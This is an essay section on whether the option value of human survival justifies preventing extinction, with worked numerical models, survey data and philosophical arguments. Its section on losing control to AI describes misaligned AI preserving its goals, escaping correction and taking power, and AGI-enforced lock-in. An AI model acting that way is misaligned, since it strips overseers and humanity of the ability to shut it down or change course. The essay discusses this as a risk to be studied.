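If extinction is reversed by chance and the new civilisation is equivalent to ours, the reversal does not change whether survival or extinction is better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that a replacement civilisation would probably be worse by our standards, and that this gives pessimists in particular a reason to support human survival.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that the values we would hold after ideal reflection probably depend partly on human culture and on how the human brain works, so our descendants are more likely than an unrelated species to share them. A powerful civilisation can shape the world to suit its values, so one that shares ours should create more of what we care about. They admitted that we can only guess whether another civilisation would be more or less compassionate than humans.

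They described two people, Ana and Chris. Ana expects humanity's future in space to be bad overall, and Chris expects it to be good. If a replacement would be worse than humanity, Ana should expect extinction to lead to something bad rather than to an empty universe, so she should be less opposed to human survival. Chris has stronger reasons to prevent extinction if he thinks the replacement's future would be bad, and weaker reasons if he thinks it would be good but less good than humanity's.

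In their derivation, *V* is the total good in humanity's future and *D* is the total harm, so survival is worth *V* − *D*. The ratio of good to harm, *V*/*D*, is *q*.

1. *Quality:* The replacement has a ratio of good to harm of *kq*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 1, its ratio is as good as humanity's.
2. *Size:* Good and harm in the replacement's future add up to *a*(*V* + *D*), where *a* is also between 0 and 1. An alien civilisation might create less of anything we care about, good or bad.
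3. *Balance:* Dividing that total in the ratio *kq* to 1 and subtracting the harm from the good gives *a*(*V* + *D*)(*kq* − 1)/(*kq* + 1).
4. *Chance:* If a replacement appears with probability *b*, extinction is worth *b* times this amount.

Ana believes that *q* is below 1. Since *k* can't be more than 1, *kq* is also below 1, and the replacement must be bad in her view. Chris believes that *q* is above 1, but *kq* could still be on either side of 1. The argument therefore always moves Ana towards survival but can move Chris in either direction.

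The size of the effect can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that Ana expects 40 units of good and 60 of harm from humanity, while Chris expects 60 of good and 40 of harm. There is a 50% chance of a replacement, whose future would contain 80% as much good and harm combined as humanity's. Each figure in the table is the advantage of survival over extinction.

| Replacement | Ana | Chris | Average |
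|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Same ratio of good to harm (*k* = 1) | −12 | +12 | 0 |
| Slightly worse ratio (*k* = 0.8) | −7.8 | +16.4 | +4.3 |
| Much worse ratio (*k* = 0.5) | 0 | +25.7 | +12.9 |

The last column applies to someone who thinks Ana and Chris are equally likely to be right. This person has no reason to prefer either outcome if nothing would replace humanity, but should prefer survival if a replacement would be worse than humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached the same conclusion from their rough estimates, which made the case for survival considerably stronger for pessimists and moderately weaker for optimists.

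How much Ana should change her view depends on how likely a replacement is. In the table, she is indifferent between survival and extinction when the replacement has half of humanity's ratio of good to harm. If the chance of a replacement were 5% instead of 50%, survival would still be worse than extinction by 18. Even if the replacement did nothing but harm, she would prefer survival only if its probability multiplied by its relative size (*ab*) exceeded 20%. So the argument is much weaker for someone who thinks that the last step to intelligence was extremely hard and that nobody else will reach our part of space.

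### Whether both would rank the futures alike

The derivation assumes that optimists and pessimists would rank possible futures in the same order, even though they disagree about which ones are worse than nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz said this seemed plausible but might be false. The assumption matters because the argument depends on Ana accepting that a replacement would be worse than humanity, and her reasons for pessimism may lead her to think otherwise.

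Suppose Ana is pessimistic because she thinks competition and indifference corrupt any powerful civilisation. She might then expect a replacement to have about the same ratio of good to harm as humanity. In the example, the chance of a replacement would reduce the advantage of extinction from 20 to 12, but it would never make survival better than extinction.

She might instead be pessimistic about humans in particular, perhaps because she thinks people are unusually cruel to other animals or unusually bad at working together. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans and be less likely to lose control of AI, though they doubted that such specific judgements were reliable. If Ana thought a replacement would have twice humanity's ratio of good to harm, survival would be worse than extinction by about 26 instead of 20, so the prospect of a replacement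 would strengthen her preference for extinction.

Ana and Chris can also agree about the ratio but disagree about which future is better. A replacement might have half of humanity's ratio of good to harm but only 30% of its total size. By Ana's count, it would contain 7.5 units of good and 22.5 of harm, a balance of −15. She would prefer it to humanity's future, which she values at −20, because it contains less of everything. Chris would value the same replacement at about −4 and humanity at +20, so he would prefer humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognised that a pessimist might consider a smaller replacement less bad than humanity, but pointed out that it would still be worse than an empty universe, so Ana should still become somewhat less opposed to survival.

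The claim that our considered values are partly human is also open to doubt. Several readers of a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article expected that their own values, after reflection, would not depend on human characteristics. If careful reflection leads any intelligent species to similar values, a replacement that reflects carefully might serve those values as well as humanity would. Our descendants might also change so much over millions of years that they would have little more in common with us than another species would. In either case *k* would be close to 1, and a pessimist would have less reason to want humans in particular to survive.

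## Whether a surviving civilisation could still be stopped or redirected

Survival could be hard to reverse and still be more reversible than extinction, because a deliberate return from extinction is so unlikely. But the option-value argument also requires that survival not be very hard to reverse. In the example with a 40% chance of a good future, survivors had to prevent about a third of the expected harm from bad futures before survival came out ahead. Critics of the argument expect people to lack the power to change course in the same futures where they lack goodwill, but even people with excellent motives could lack that power, and several developments could take it from them permanently.

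### Ending, halting and changing course

People could reverse survival by ending their civilisation, by halting its expansion into space, or by changing its course while it continues. MacAskill's pessimist relies on ending it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered halting expansion, and Bostrom mainly had a change of course in mind.

Ending a civilisation is the hardest option, because it takes either almost universal agreement or killing, and nobody can reverse it if it was a mistake.

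If a civilisation halts its expansion, people give up only something they do not yet have, and they and their descendants can carry on at home. Halting could still prevent nearly as much harm as ending the civilisation would. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so if harm grows with territory, a civilisation that stays around the Sun would do almost none of the harm of one that goes everywhere. But halting would not help victims at home. In one of Forethought's examples of a terrible future, the solar system's resources alone support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain.

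To change course, people need only agree that a particular practice is wrong. A society could give up factory farming without deciding whether humanity should exist. Groups can also make such changes one at a time and reverse any that turn out to be mistaken.

Counting all three ways can make a large difference. Suppose, in the same example, that people could end 5% of bad futures, halt another 10% before they did much harm, and turn another 15% into futures worth 50. These numbers are invented, and the 40% chance of a good future is assumed not to include such rescues already.

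| What people can do | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 |
| End a bad future | −17 |
| End or halt it | −11 |
| End, halt or improve it | +2.5 |

Someone who thinks only about ending a surviving civilisation would underestimate the option value of survival, because people could also halt the civilisation's expansion or change its course. These three choices have different deadlines. People have to halt expansion before it gets out of reach, and ending a civilisation becomes much harder once it has spread. They can change its course for as long as somebody who wants the change has control.

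### Settling space

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares the galaxy to an archipelago in which settlers would again live apart. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and an exchange between opposite sides of the galaxy would take about 200,000 years. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale), DiGiovanni argues that if settlement begins before people have reflected together for long enough, these distances could leave the resulting civilisations much less able to coordinate on any moral priority.

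Settlement might also be hard to call back. If ships leave at half the speed of light and people on Earth send an order to stop ten years later, the order, travelling at the speed of light, reaches the leading ships 20 years after they left. If the ships travel at 99% of the speed of light, it reaches them 1,000 years after they left. In general, an order sent *t* years after departure reaches ships travelling at a fraction *u* of the speed of light *t*/(1 − *u*) years after departure.

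| Speed of ships | Order sent after 10 years | Order sent after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 20 years | 600 years |
| 80% | 50 years | 1,500 years |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 30,000 years |

The last column uses the 300 years of study in MacAskill's model. Ships that stopped to build settlements would receive the order sooner, but they might already have done much of what the order was meant to prevent.

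Nobody knows how soon this could happen. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argued that humanity could probably launch a settlement of other galaxies in the foreseeable future. It also found that a civilisation that already spanned the stars would need only modest energy and resources to settle the entire reachable universe. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

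A full programme would need an enormous industry in space, since the Sun's output in one hour equals about two billion years of humanity's present energy use. A single group would need far less to start. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes about 2% of the energy humanity uses in a year, not counting losses or the energy needed to slow down. If the cargo could build copies of itself, one successful arrival might be enough.

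A single defector can defeat a decision to hold back. If 100 groups can launch and each independently has a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do so is only about 37%.

Once groups have settled space, a single defector may matter less. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a group could probably defend a star system against a much stronger attacker, because the attacker would have to aim at precise locations from light years away, while the defender could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, outsiders could neither force a cruel group to stop nor prevent it from reforming. If 100 groups held equal shares of space and half of them reformed, about half of the harm would end. A group that chose to die out might leave its territory to its neighbours, so reforming would do more good than dying out.

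Star systems may not stay easy to defend. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. If star systems could be conquered, a society might be replaced by a better one or, equally, by a worse one.

The best reason to expect people to keep control of space settlement is that they could build the machines to wait for permission before spreading further. In Forethought's description, the first craft carry AI and tiny robots that build an industrial base, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. But another group could build machines that don't wait for permission, so people would still have to agree on the rule before anyone launched.

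### Regimes that nobody can remove

Even on one planet, a regime could last so long that its subjects never get a chance to change course. Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, later generations had different values, or new inventions, disasters and foreign rivals disrupted their plans. Forethought argues that advanced technology could remove most of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely, choose the values of the next generation, foresee disasters and eventually have no new technologies left to discover.

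*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how this might work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task people can. As Forethought explains the paper's argument, a government that dominated the world could proceed as follows.

1. *Goal:* It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to enforce it.
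2. *Power:* It lets the AGI run the country, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that do not.
3. *Copies:* It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. *Checks:* It reloads the original AGI from time to time to test whether later versions still have the same goals.

Forethought compares the last step to letting the US Supreme Court ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Individual countries could lock in their own institutions without any government ruling the world, and two countries could bind each other with a treaty that their machines enforced.

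Forethought points out that in many of the cases people call lock-in, the rulers could change society but will not. A world dictator could end a bad future more easily than any parliament, since nobody else would have to agree. The dictator's subjects might want to end it but have no power to do so. If a constitution also bound the people who wrote it, nobody would be able to change course.

A lasting institution can also keep choices open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large reduction in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. Society can still change under this definition. People could lock in a procedure for reflection and amendment, including a way to halt expansion, and leave the results open. A lock-in can also prevent something worse, as a reply in the comments on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* points out.

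People could lose the ability to change a regime long before the regime is permanent. Forethought describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government might reach AGI during one of these periods and never have to give up power.

The strength of this argument depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. If each period carries a 10% chance of losing power, the government has only a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore works only if rulers keep getting better at holding power.

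History seems to count against lasting stability, because almost everything people have tried to make permanent has changed. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This analogy shows that past change does not rule out lasting stability, but it gives no reason to think that a society has a stable state to settle into. That reason has to come from the technology, and no one has yet built an AI that could keep a complicated set of goals unchanged for thousands of years.

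In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson, who proposed the model of expanding alien civilisations, doubted that any power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. Of MacAskill's scenarios, only a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI seemed to him even remotely able to produce this, and he was sceptical of that too. He added that even a power that controlled the Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. Such competition would be a reversal by chance, since it would come whether the power was good or bad, and only after a very long time.

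MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is more likely than extinction. He has estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Even if this personal judgement is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain. Some of that may depend on chance, and some on what later people decide.

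### Losing control to AI

The constitution enforced by AI depends on its makers being able to give the AI the goals they want. If they fail, people could lose control altogether. DiGiovanni explains that an AI that judges its plans by its present goals will usually have a reason to preserve those goals, because a later version with different goals would no longer pursue them. If the first AI able to defeat its rivals could also stop humans from interfering, its goals might shape everything that followed.

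People would then lose all three ways of reversing survival at once. They could not shut the system down, stop it from settling space, or change what it did. This could happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive as people have kept giant pandas.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents. A passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* gives the example of misaligned AI, which has goals its makers did not intend. The share of harm from such futures limits what the option can achieve. In the example where survivors must prevent a third of the expected harm, the argument fails if more than two-thirds of the harm comes from futures that humans do not control, even if people would prevent all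 the rest.

A civilisation could lose the ability to stop or redirect itself before anyone noticed that something was wrong. For example, an AI might become too powerful to correct years before its goals led to a bad future.

People may be able to keep control, because DiGiovanni's scenario requires one AI both to beat all the others and to lock in its goals. If many systems improve gradually instead, people may notice small failures and correct them before larger ones occur, and the systems' owners may check one another. Even then, people could hand over control bit by bit and find that they could not take it back.

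AI that stays under human control could even strengthen the option. Countries that want to delay settling space need to know that no one else is launching. Forethought suggests that future researchers might understand an AGI well enough to verify that all the police and military machines in two countries will enforce a treaty. Such a treaty could ban settlement for a century, preventing a single defector from deciding for everyone, and then expire. But the same technology could also entrench a bad regime.

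There may be little time to stop or redirect a surviving civilisation. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* (2025), MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would begin within ten years at over one in three. He expected many of the technologies that make lock-in possible to follow in quick succession. If this forecast is right, then unless people deliberately slow the process down, they may have only a few decades before somebody else decides for them, instead of the 300 years in MacAskill's earlier model.

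### If survival stays fragile

Instead of becoming too stable, survival might remain so fragile that humanity dies out by accident before it can use the option. The philosopher David Thorstad examined the effect of continuing risk in *High risk, low reward*.

Thorstad began with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

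v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. Halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century of human life in either case, because when risk is higher, halving it adds more to the chance of survival but the future people might reach is shorter.

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. They believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technologies but has not yet learned to manage them. Thorstad modelled this as *N* centuries of high risk followed by permanently low risk. The next table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

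| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Preventing extinction today has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compared humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. That person should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

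The models matter a lot for MacAskill's pessimist, although Thorstad did not apply them to option value. The next table adds Thorstad's risks to that example and keeps the 80% confidence that new lives are bad, the three centuries of study and the ten billion people per century.

| Risk of extinction | Expected length of the future | Waiting compared with extinction now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 centuries | −7.6 billion |
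| 0.1% in every century | 999 centuries | +2.0 trillion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | About 6,400 centuries | +12.8 trillion |

In the top row, waiting is worse than extinction even though humanity would certainly stop creating new lives if it learned that they were bad. This is because people live through the centuries of study first, and humanity has only a 51% chance of surviving long enough to use the answer. Waiting is better only if that chance is above 75%, which means the extinction risk must be below about 9% per century.

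The accidents considered earlier struck before a civilisation had done much good or harm. Here the risk of accidents continues throughout, so more of the centuries after the decision are lost than of those before it. The option loses value because accidents end the good futures that people were waiting to discover.

Thorstad doubted that anyone had shown the risk would fall far enough, which in the example means a 2,000-fold drop, from 20% to 0.01%. Greater wisdom might help, but Thorstad thought its supporters had not explained how it would reduce the risk so much. Uniting the world's nations, for instance, would give each country a reason to care about everyone instead of only its own people. But this could make the risk seem at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of humanity, and less than seven times as important to China or India, which each have more than 15%.

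Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. As societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the most feared dangers come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best way, but they often don't when the benefits go to other countries or later generations.

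The remaining hope is that humanity will be safer once it lives on many planets. Thorstad accepted this for asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord estimates that all natural risks over the next century amount to one in 10,000, a small part of a total existential risk of one in six. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably follow people to Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but Thorstad did not expect people to spread that far for many millennia, much later than Forethought thinks possible.

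Some of these routes to safety would weaken the option they were supposed to protect. A civilisation spread over thousands of stars would be as hard to stop on purpose as to destroy by accident. Thorstad also mentioned, but did not examine, the idea that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority. That authority might prevent extinction for ever but be impossible to remove. Growing wiser would avoid this problem, since wiser people could reduce the risk and still change their minds.

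In the 2025 online discussion with MacAskill, Mogensen said that extinction is highly stable, and that survival should become highly stable too if humanity gets through a time of perils. Changes in values and institutions seemed to him much more likely to fade, unless some event locked them in. MacAskill replied that a change could still have a lasting effect by influencing a later lock-in.

The possibility Mogensen described, in which survival is stable but values are not, is fairly favourable to option value. Humanity would last long enough to learn, and no regime could prevent later people from changing course. Drift alone would reverse bad values only by chance, because good values can fade as easily as bad ones, but people can also try to improve a society whose values can drift. MacAskill's reply implies that this openness may be temporary. People could use the option after the risk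 of extinction has fallen and before a lock-in, but there may be no such period if the same institutions bring about both.

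## Whether later generations would judge better and act on their judgement

Even if there is such a period, and people in it have the power to stop or redirect their civilisation, they would still have to find out whether their future would be bad, agree about it, and act even if that meant sacrificing something. MacAskill took all of this for granted in his model.

### What waiting could settle

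In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Jim Buhler (2025) lists questions that bear on whether preventing extinction does good in the long run. Later generations would be better placed to answer some of these questions than others.

| Question | What later people might learn | What could stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Will humanity stop farming animals that have miserable lives? | Whether it has stopped so far | The practice could return |
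| Can digital minds suffer? | Much more about how minds work | Behaviour may not reveal experience |
| Would settling space go well? | How the first settlements turned out | The other ships may already have left |
| What would have replaced humanity? | How common life is elsewhere | Survivors cannot observe the alternative |
| How much happiness makes up for extreme suffering? | Better arguments | No observation answers it |

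An answer adds option value only if it arrives in time and could change what people do. Research on minds could meet both conditions, but evidence about space settlement might arrive too late, because the best of it would come from trying to settle space.

MacAskill's pessimist doubts that creating new lives is good at all, a question like the one in the last row. In an interview included in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill admitted that it may sound self-serving for a moral philosopher to call moral philosophy incredibly important. He thought its importance followed for anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and believes moral philosophy can make at least some progress. A person who denies that progress is possible should expect little from waiting, except where new facts would change their mind.

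MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would work out what to value before doing anything irreversible. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress for so long could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* doubts that anyone could arrange such a period, since it would require strict limits on what people may do, and warns that bad values could win in the end. The commenter concludes that reflecting later is no substitute for reflecting now.

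### Whether moral views would converge

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in the essay *Convergence and Compromise*, asked whether a society that avoided extinction and tyranny would end up aiming at a near-best future. One way this could happen is if most people converged on the correct moral view and were motivated to act on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this unlikely. If there are moral truths, people might recognise them without caring enough to follow them, and if there are none, people who start with different values have no obvious reason to end up with the same ones. Agreement today is weak evidence of future convergence, because people with very different ultimate aims often want the same things for now, such as health and wealth. They might stop agreeing once technology could give each of them exactly what they wanted.

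They were more hopeful about compromise. Groups that disagree may care most about different things, and each can give up what matters less to it. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) recommends such a bargain. Tomasik expects space settlement to increase total suffering even if human values guide it, but suggests that people who share this concern should let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. Compromise is also risky, because a group can gain by threatening to bring about what another group most fears. And it only helps groups that already have some power.

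Others expect more agreement. In an exchange in *All of Brian_Tomasik's Comments + Replies*, Tomasik asked the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt whether he was more optimistic that different ways of reflecting would lead to similar values, or that our descendants would actually reflect. Greenblatt said he was more optimistic about both, and called his picture of reflection "simple". He did not defend this picture there, so the exchange shows that informed people disagree but gives little reason to side with either.

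The option-value argument requires less convergence than MacAskill and Moorhouse were looking for, because people can recognise a bad future without agreeing on the best one. If a future contained almost nothing but suffering, people of nearly every moral view would condemn it. Disagreement would matter more in Gloor's "flawed paradise", where most people are happy and a few are constantly miserable. People there might reflect for centuries and still disagree about whether their own future was bad.

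Later generations could also converge on the wrong values. Buhler suggests that civilisations that expand through space will tend to hold values that favour expansion, and that concern for the suffering they cause would not help them expand. The same pressure could act on human groups. If the groups most eager to grow left the most descendants, later people might come to agree simply because few doubters were left.

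### How people judge extinction now

Surveys give some idea of how people would approach the decision. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 Americans, 78% of whom called human extinction bad. Asked how strongly they felt that extinction needed to be prevented, they averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, they averaged 4.5, close to the midpoint. The public therefore seems undecided on the question that MacAskill's pessimist wants later people to answer.

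Schubert and colleagues then used a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

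Some participants considered a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, participants were asked to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they were told that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. The students saw only the original version and the fourth.

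| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

All the differences from the original version were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation among Americans. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the lost future.

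These answers are mildly encouraging for option value, because people changed their judgement in response to information about the future, judging extinction to be worse when told the future would be utopian. In the first study, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. But no version in the table described a terrible future, so the studies don't show whether people would accept extinction to avoid one.

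Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how important they thought prevention was compared with other issues. People may therefore change their opinion of an imaginary case more readily than their priorities, which matters because option value depends on what they do.

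Neither set of studies can predict what people will think in a thousand years. Public opinion on slavery in 1700 would have been a poor guide to opinion in 1900. Most participants also presumably found the present tolerable, and they were judging a catastrophe, not a decision that humanity had reached together. The studies do show that people today feel a strong duty to prevent extinction, so a later generation that came to favour extinction would have to overcome that feeling or have lost it.

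### The conflict facing the last generations

Even a generation that knew its future was bad would have something to lose by letting humanity end. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons to prolong humanity's existence are *partial*, meaning that they depend on people's own attachments and projects. Scientists, campaigners and artists often count on later people to continue their work, and a generation with no successors loses this. Following the philosopher James Lenman, Handfield compares that generation's dismay to that of a couple who hoped for children and discover that they cannot have any.

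Handfield uses a small model. Generation *i* has wellbeing

w<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>(n),

where *n* is the total number of generations there will ever be. The *private goods*, p<sub>i</sub>, are those that the generation produces and enjoys itself. The *shared goods*, s<sub>i</sub>(n), come from later generations carrying on its projects. Either amount can be negative. Later people could disgrace their ancestors by committing terrible injustices, for example.

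The conflict arises when the next generation would have wretched lives but would still continue its predecessors' projects. Suppose that having successors gives a generation 20 units of shared goods, and that each new generation would have private goods worth −30. If the present generation has successors, it gains 20 and the total falls by 10. Each later generation faces the same choice, and each gains 20 by continuing while the total falls by another 10.

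Handfield argues that these partial reasons do not cancel out, even though some generation has to be the last. Delay benefits the people who would otherwise be last, and it makes nobody worse off, since the people who end up last would not otherwise have existed. So on this way of counting there is always a reason to put extinction off, however bad things get. The impartial reason to stop depends on accepting that it is better for sufficiently wretched lives not to exist.

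Handfield thought humanity was almost certain to reach this conflict if it lasted long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. Ten or twenty miserable generations would not bring it about, because happier ones might follow. This is a problem for option value, since people who want to continue have a respectable reason to do so as long as later flourishing is possible. Handfield expected them to show some "motivated blindness" about when the time had come.

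The timescale is different for someone with a pessimistic theory of value, on which, as Handfield notes, the future is unrelentingly grim already. A downside-focused person who relies on later people to stop is therefore relying on them to make this sacrifice relatively soon, under conditions that most of them would consider good.

People might still follow their conscience. Many believe that harming the innocent for one's own benefit is wrong. Handfield points out that if creating wretched lives harms the people who live them, then prolonging the species for the sake of one's projects may be forbidden and extinction would be compulsory. The sacrifice would also be much smaller if people only had to halt expansion into space, since they would still have successors at home. Handfield's conflict mainly counts against the option to end humanity, on which MacAskill's pessimist depends.

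### When the choice passes to other people

A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, apparently the philosopher Magnus Vinding, observes that option value also brings "option disvalue", because whoever receives a choice may use it to make things worse.

In the comment mentioned earlier, Tomasik wrote that even a thoughtful humanity might choose the opposite of what one would choose oneself. People might, for instance, care more about free will than about preventing harm. Tomasik compared them to machines that care only about paperclips. Such machines might reflect at length on whether paperclips should be green or blue, but their reflection would not reassure anyone who cares about something else. Tomasik added that even keeping the choice for oneself isn't entirely safe, because people can lose their ideals or become selfish.

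The example with a 40% chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 60% chance of a bad one, worth −100, can show how much this matters. Suppose that later people always act on their verdict, and that it matches the verdict we would reach with full knowledge and ideal reflection with probability *m*. They stop bad futures with probability *m* and good ones with probability 1 − *m*, so survival is worth

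40m − 60(1 − m) = 100m − 60.

Without any later choice it would be worth −20.

| Chance that their verdict matches ours (m) | Value of survival | Change due to their having the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +40 | +60 |
| 80% | +20 | +40 |
| 60% | 0 | +20 |
| 40% | −20 | 0 |
| 20% | −40 | −20 |

The bottom row, where later people usually choose wrongly by our standards, shows option disvalue. Between 40% and 60%, having the choice raises the value of survival, but not enough to make it better than extinction.

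People may also be reluctant to stop, and so act on only some of their verdicts in favour of stopping. If their verdicts are right 80% of the time, they must act on at least half of the verdicts in favour of stopping for survival to break even. If they are right 70% of the time, they must act on at least two-thirds. Good judgement and willingness to stop can partly make up for each other, but if verdicts are right less than 60% of the time (*m* < 60%), survival does not break even however willing people are to stop.

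People could stop a good future by mistake without malice. Handfield describes people who foresee that their descendants will destroy everything they cherish and replace it with practices they find hateful. These people might prefer humanity to end, even though their descendants would consider their own lives good. Handfield considers this less likely than the opposite conflict, because such sharp breaks in culture are improbable. But the risk would build up over time. If humanity had a 0.1% chance per century of ending a good future by mistake, the chance over 1,000 centuries would be about 63%.

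One safeguard would be to require several generations to agree. Suppose each generation judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If humanity stops only when three generations in a row vote to stop, the chance of ending a good future falls from 20% to 0.8%. The chance of ending a bad one also falls, from 80% to 51%, and the value of survival drops from +20 to about +10. Requiring only a majority of the three would raise the value to about +30. These figures ignore the harm done while people wait for the later votes, and generations that learn from one another will often share the same mistakes.

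If we distrust later people's judgement, we should also ask how far to trust our own. MacAskill thinks we are probably making major moral errors now, as earlier generations did while feeling sure of themselves. In the example, a person who chose extinction today because of a 60% chance of a bad future would be right 60% of the time. Survival is better than extinction exactly when *m* is above 60%. So when the stakes are equal, we should pass the choice on if later people are more likely to be right than we are, even if they are not especially wise.

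This reply works for people who see their moral views as attempts to get something right and would welcome correction. Tomasik worries that later people will simply want different things. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering need not conclude that they were mistaken because a future majority disagrees with them, and the majority need not conclude that it is mistaken because they disagree. Past moral change cannot settle the matter, since every generation judges its predecessors by its own standards and so tends to see its own views as an improvement.

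### Whether anyone can estimate the balance

All these calculations need an estimate of *m*, and some writers doubt that anyone can make one. Buhler argues that beliefs about which actions improve the far future depend on *judgement calls*, intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines, and that evolution never penalised anyone for getting these judgement calls wrong. Buhler concludes that we should have no view about which actions make the far future better.

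The option-value argument may seem to avoid this difficulty by leaving the judgement to others. Buhler answers that it needs three judgement calls of its own:

1. Later people will be more confident than we are about whether preventing extinction is good.
2. Their verdict will be correct.
3. If they find that it is good, we will have done more good by surviving than the harm we will have done if they find that it is bad. This has to allow for their ability to make up for our mistake.

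Buhler rejects the response that the unknown effects of survival cancel out. We have some reasons to think that a civilisation which replaced ours would do better, such as its greater experience, and some to think that it would do worse, such as the values that successful expansion selects for. Being unable to weigh these reasons is different from having none, and it does not justify assigning 50% to each outcome as we would with a fair coin.

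The commenter OscarD compared the problem to predicting the 2024 US presidential election, where informed people disagreed but could still pool what they knew. Buhler accepted that election forecasts also involve judgement calls, but pointed to evidence that some people are good at them. But if one person gives a 53% chance that an action improves the far future and another gives 45%, Buhler sees no reason to trust either estimate more than a random guess.

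The appeal to evolution seems the weaker part of this argument. Evolution did not select for skill at quantum physics either, yet people became good at it because experiments exposed their mistakes. Nobody can check a forecast about the next million years this way, which would be a problem wherever our intuitions came from. Their origin matters more if it biases them in one direction. In a follow-up essay, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler asks whether optimism about humanity's future comes from a source that tracks the truth or from something like an evolutionary pressure to favour having children.

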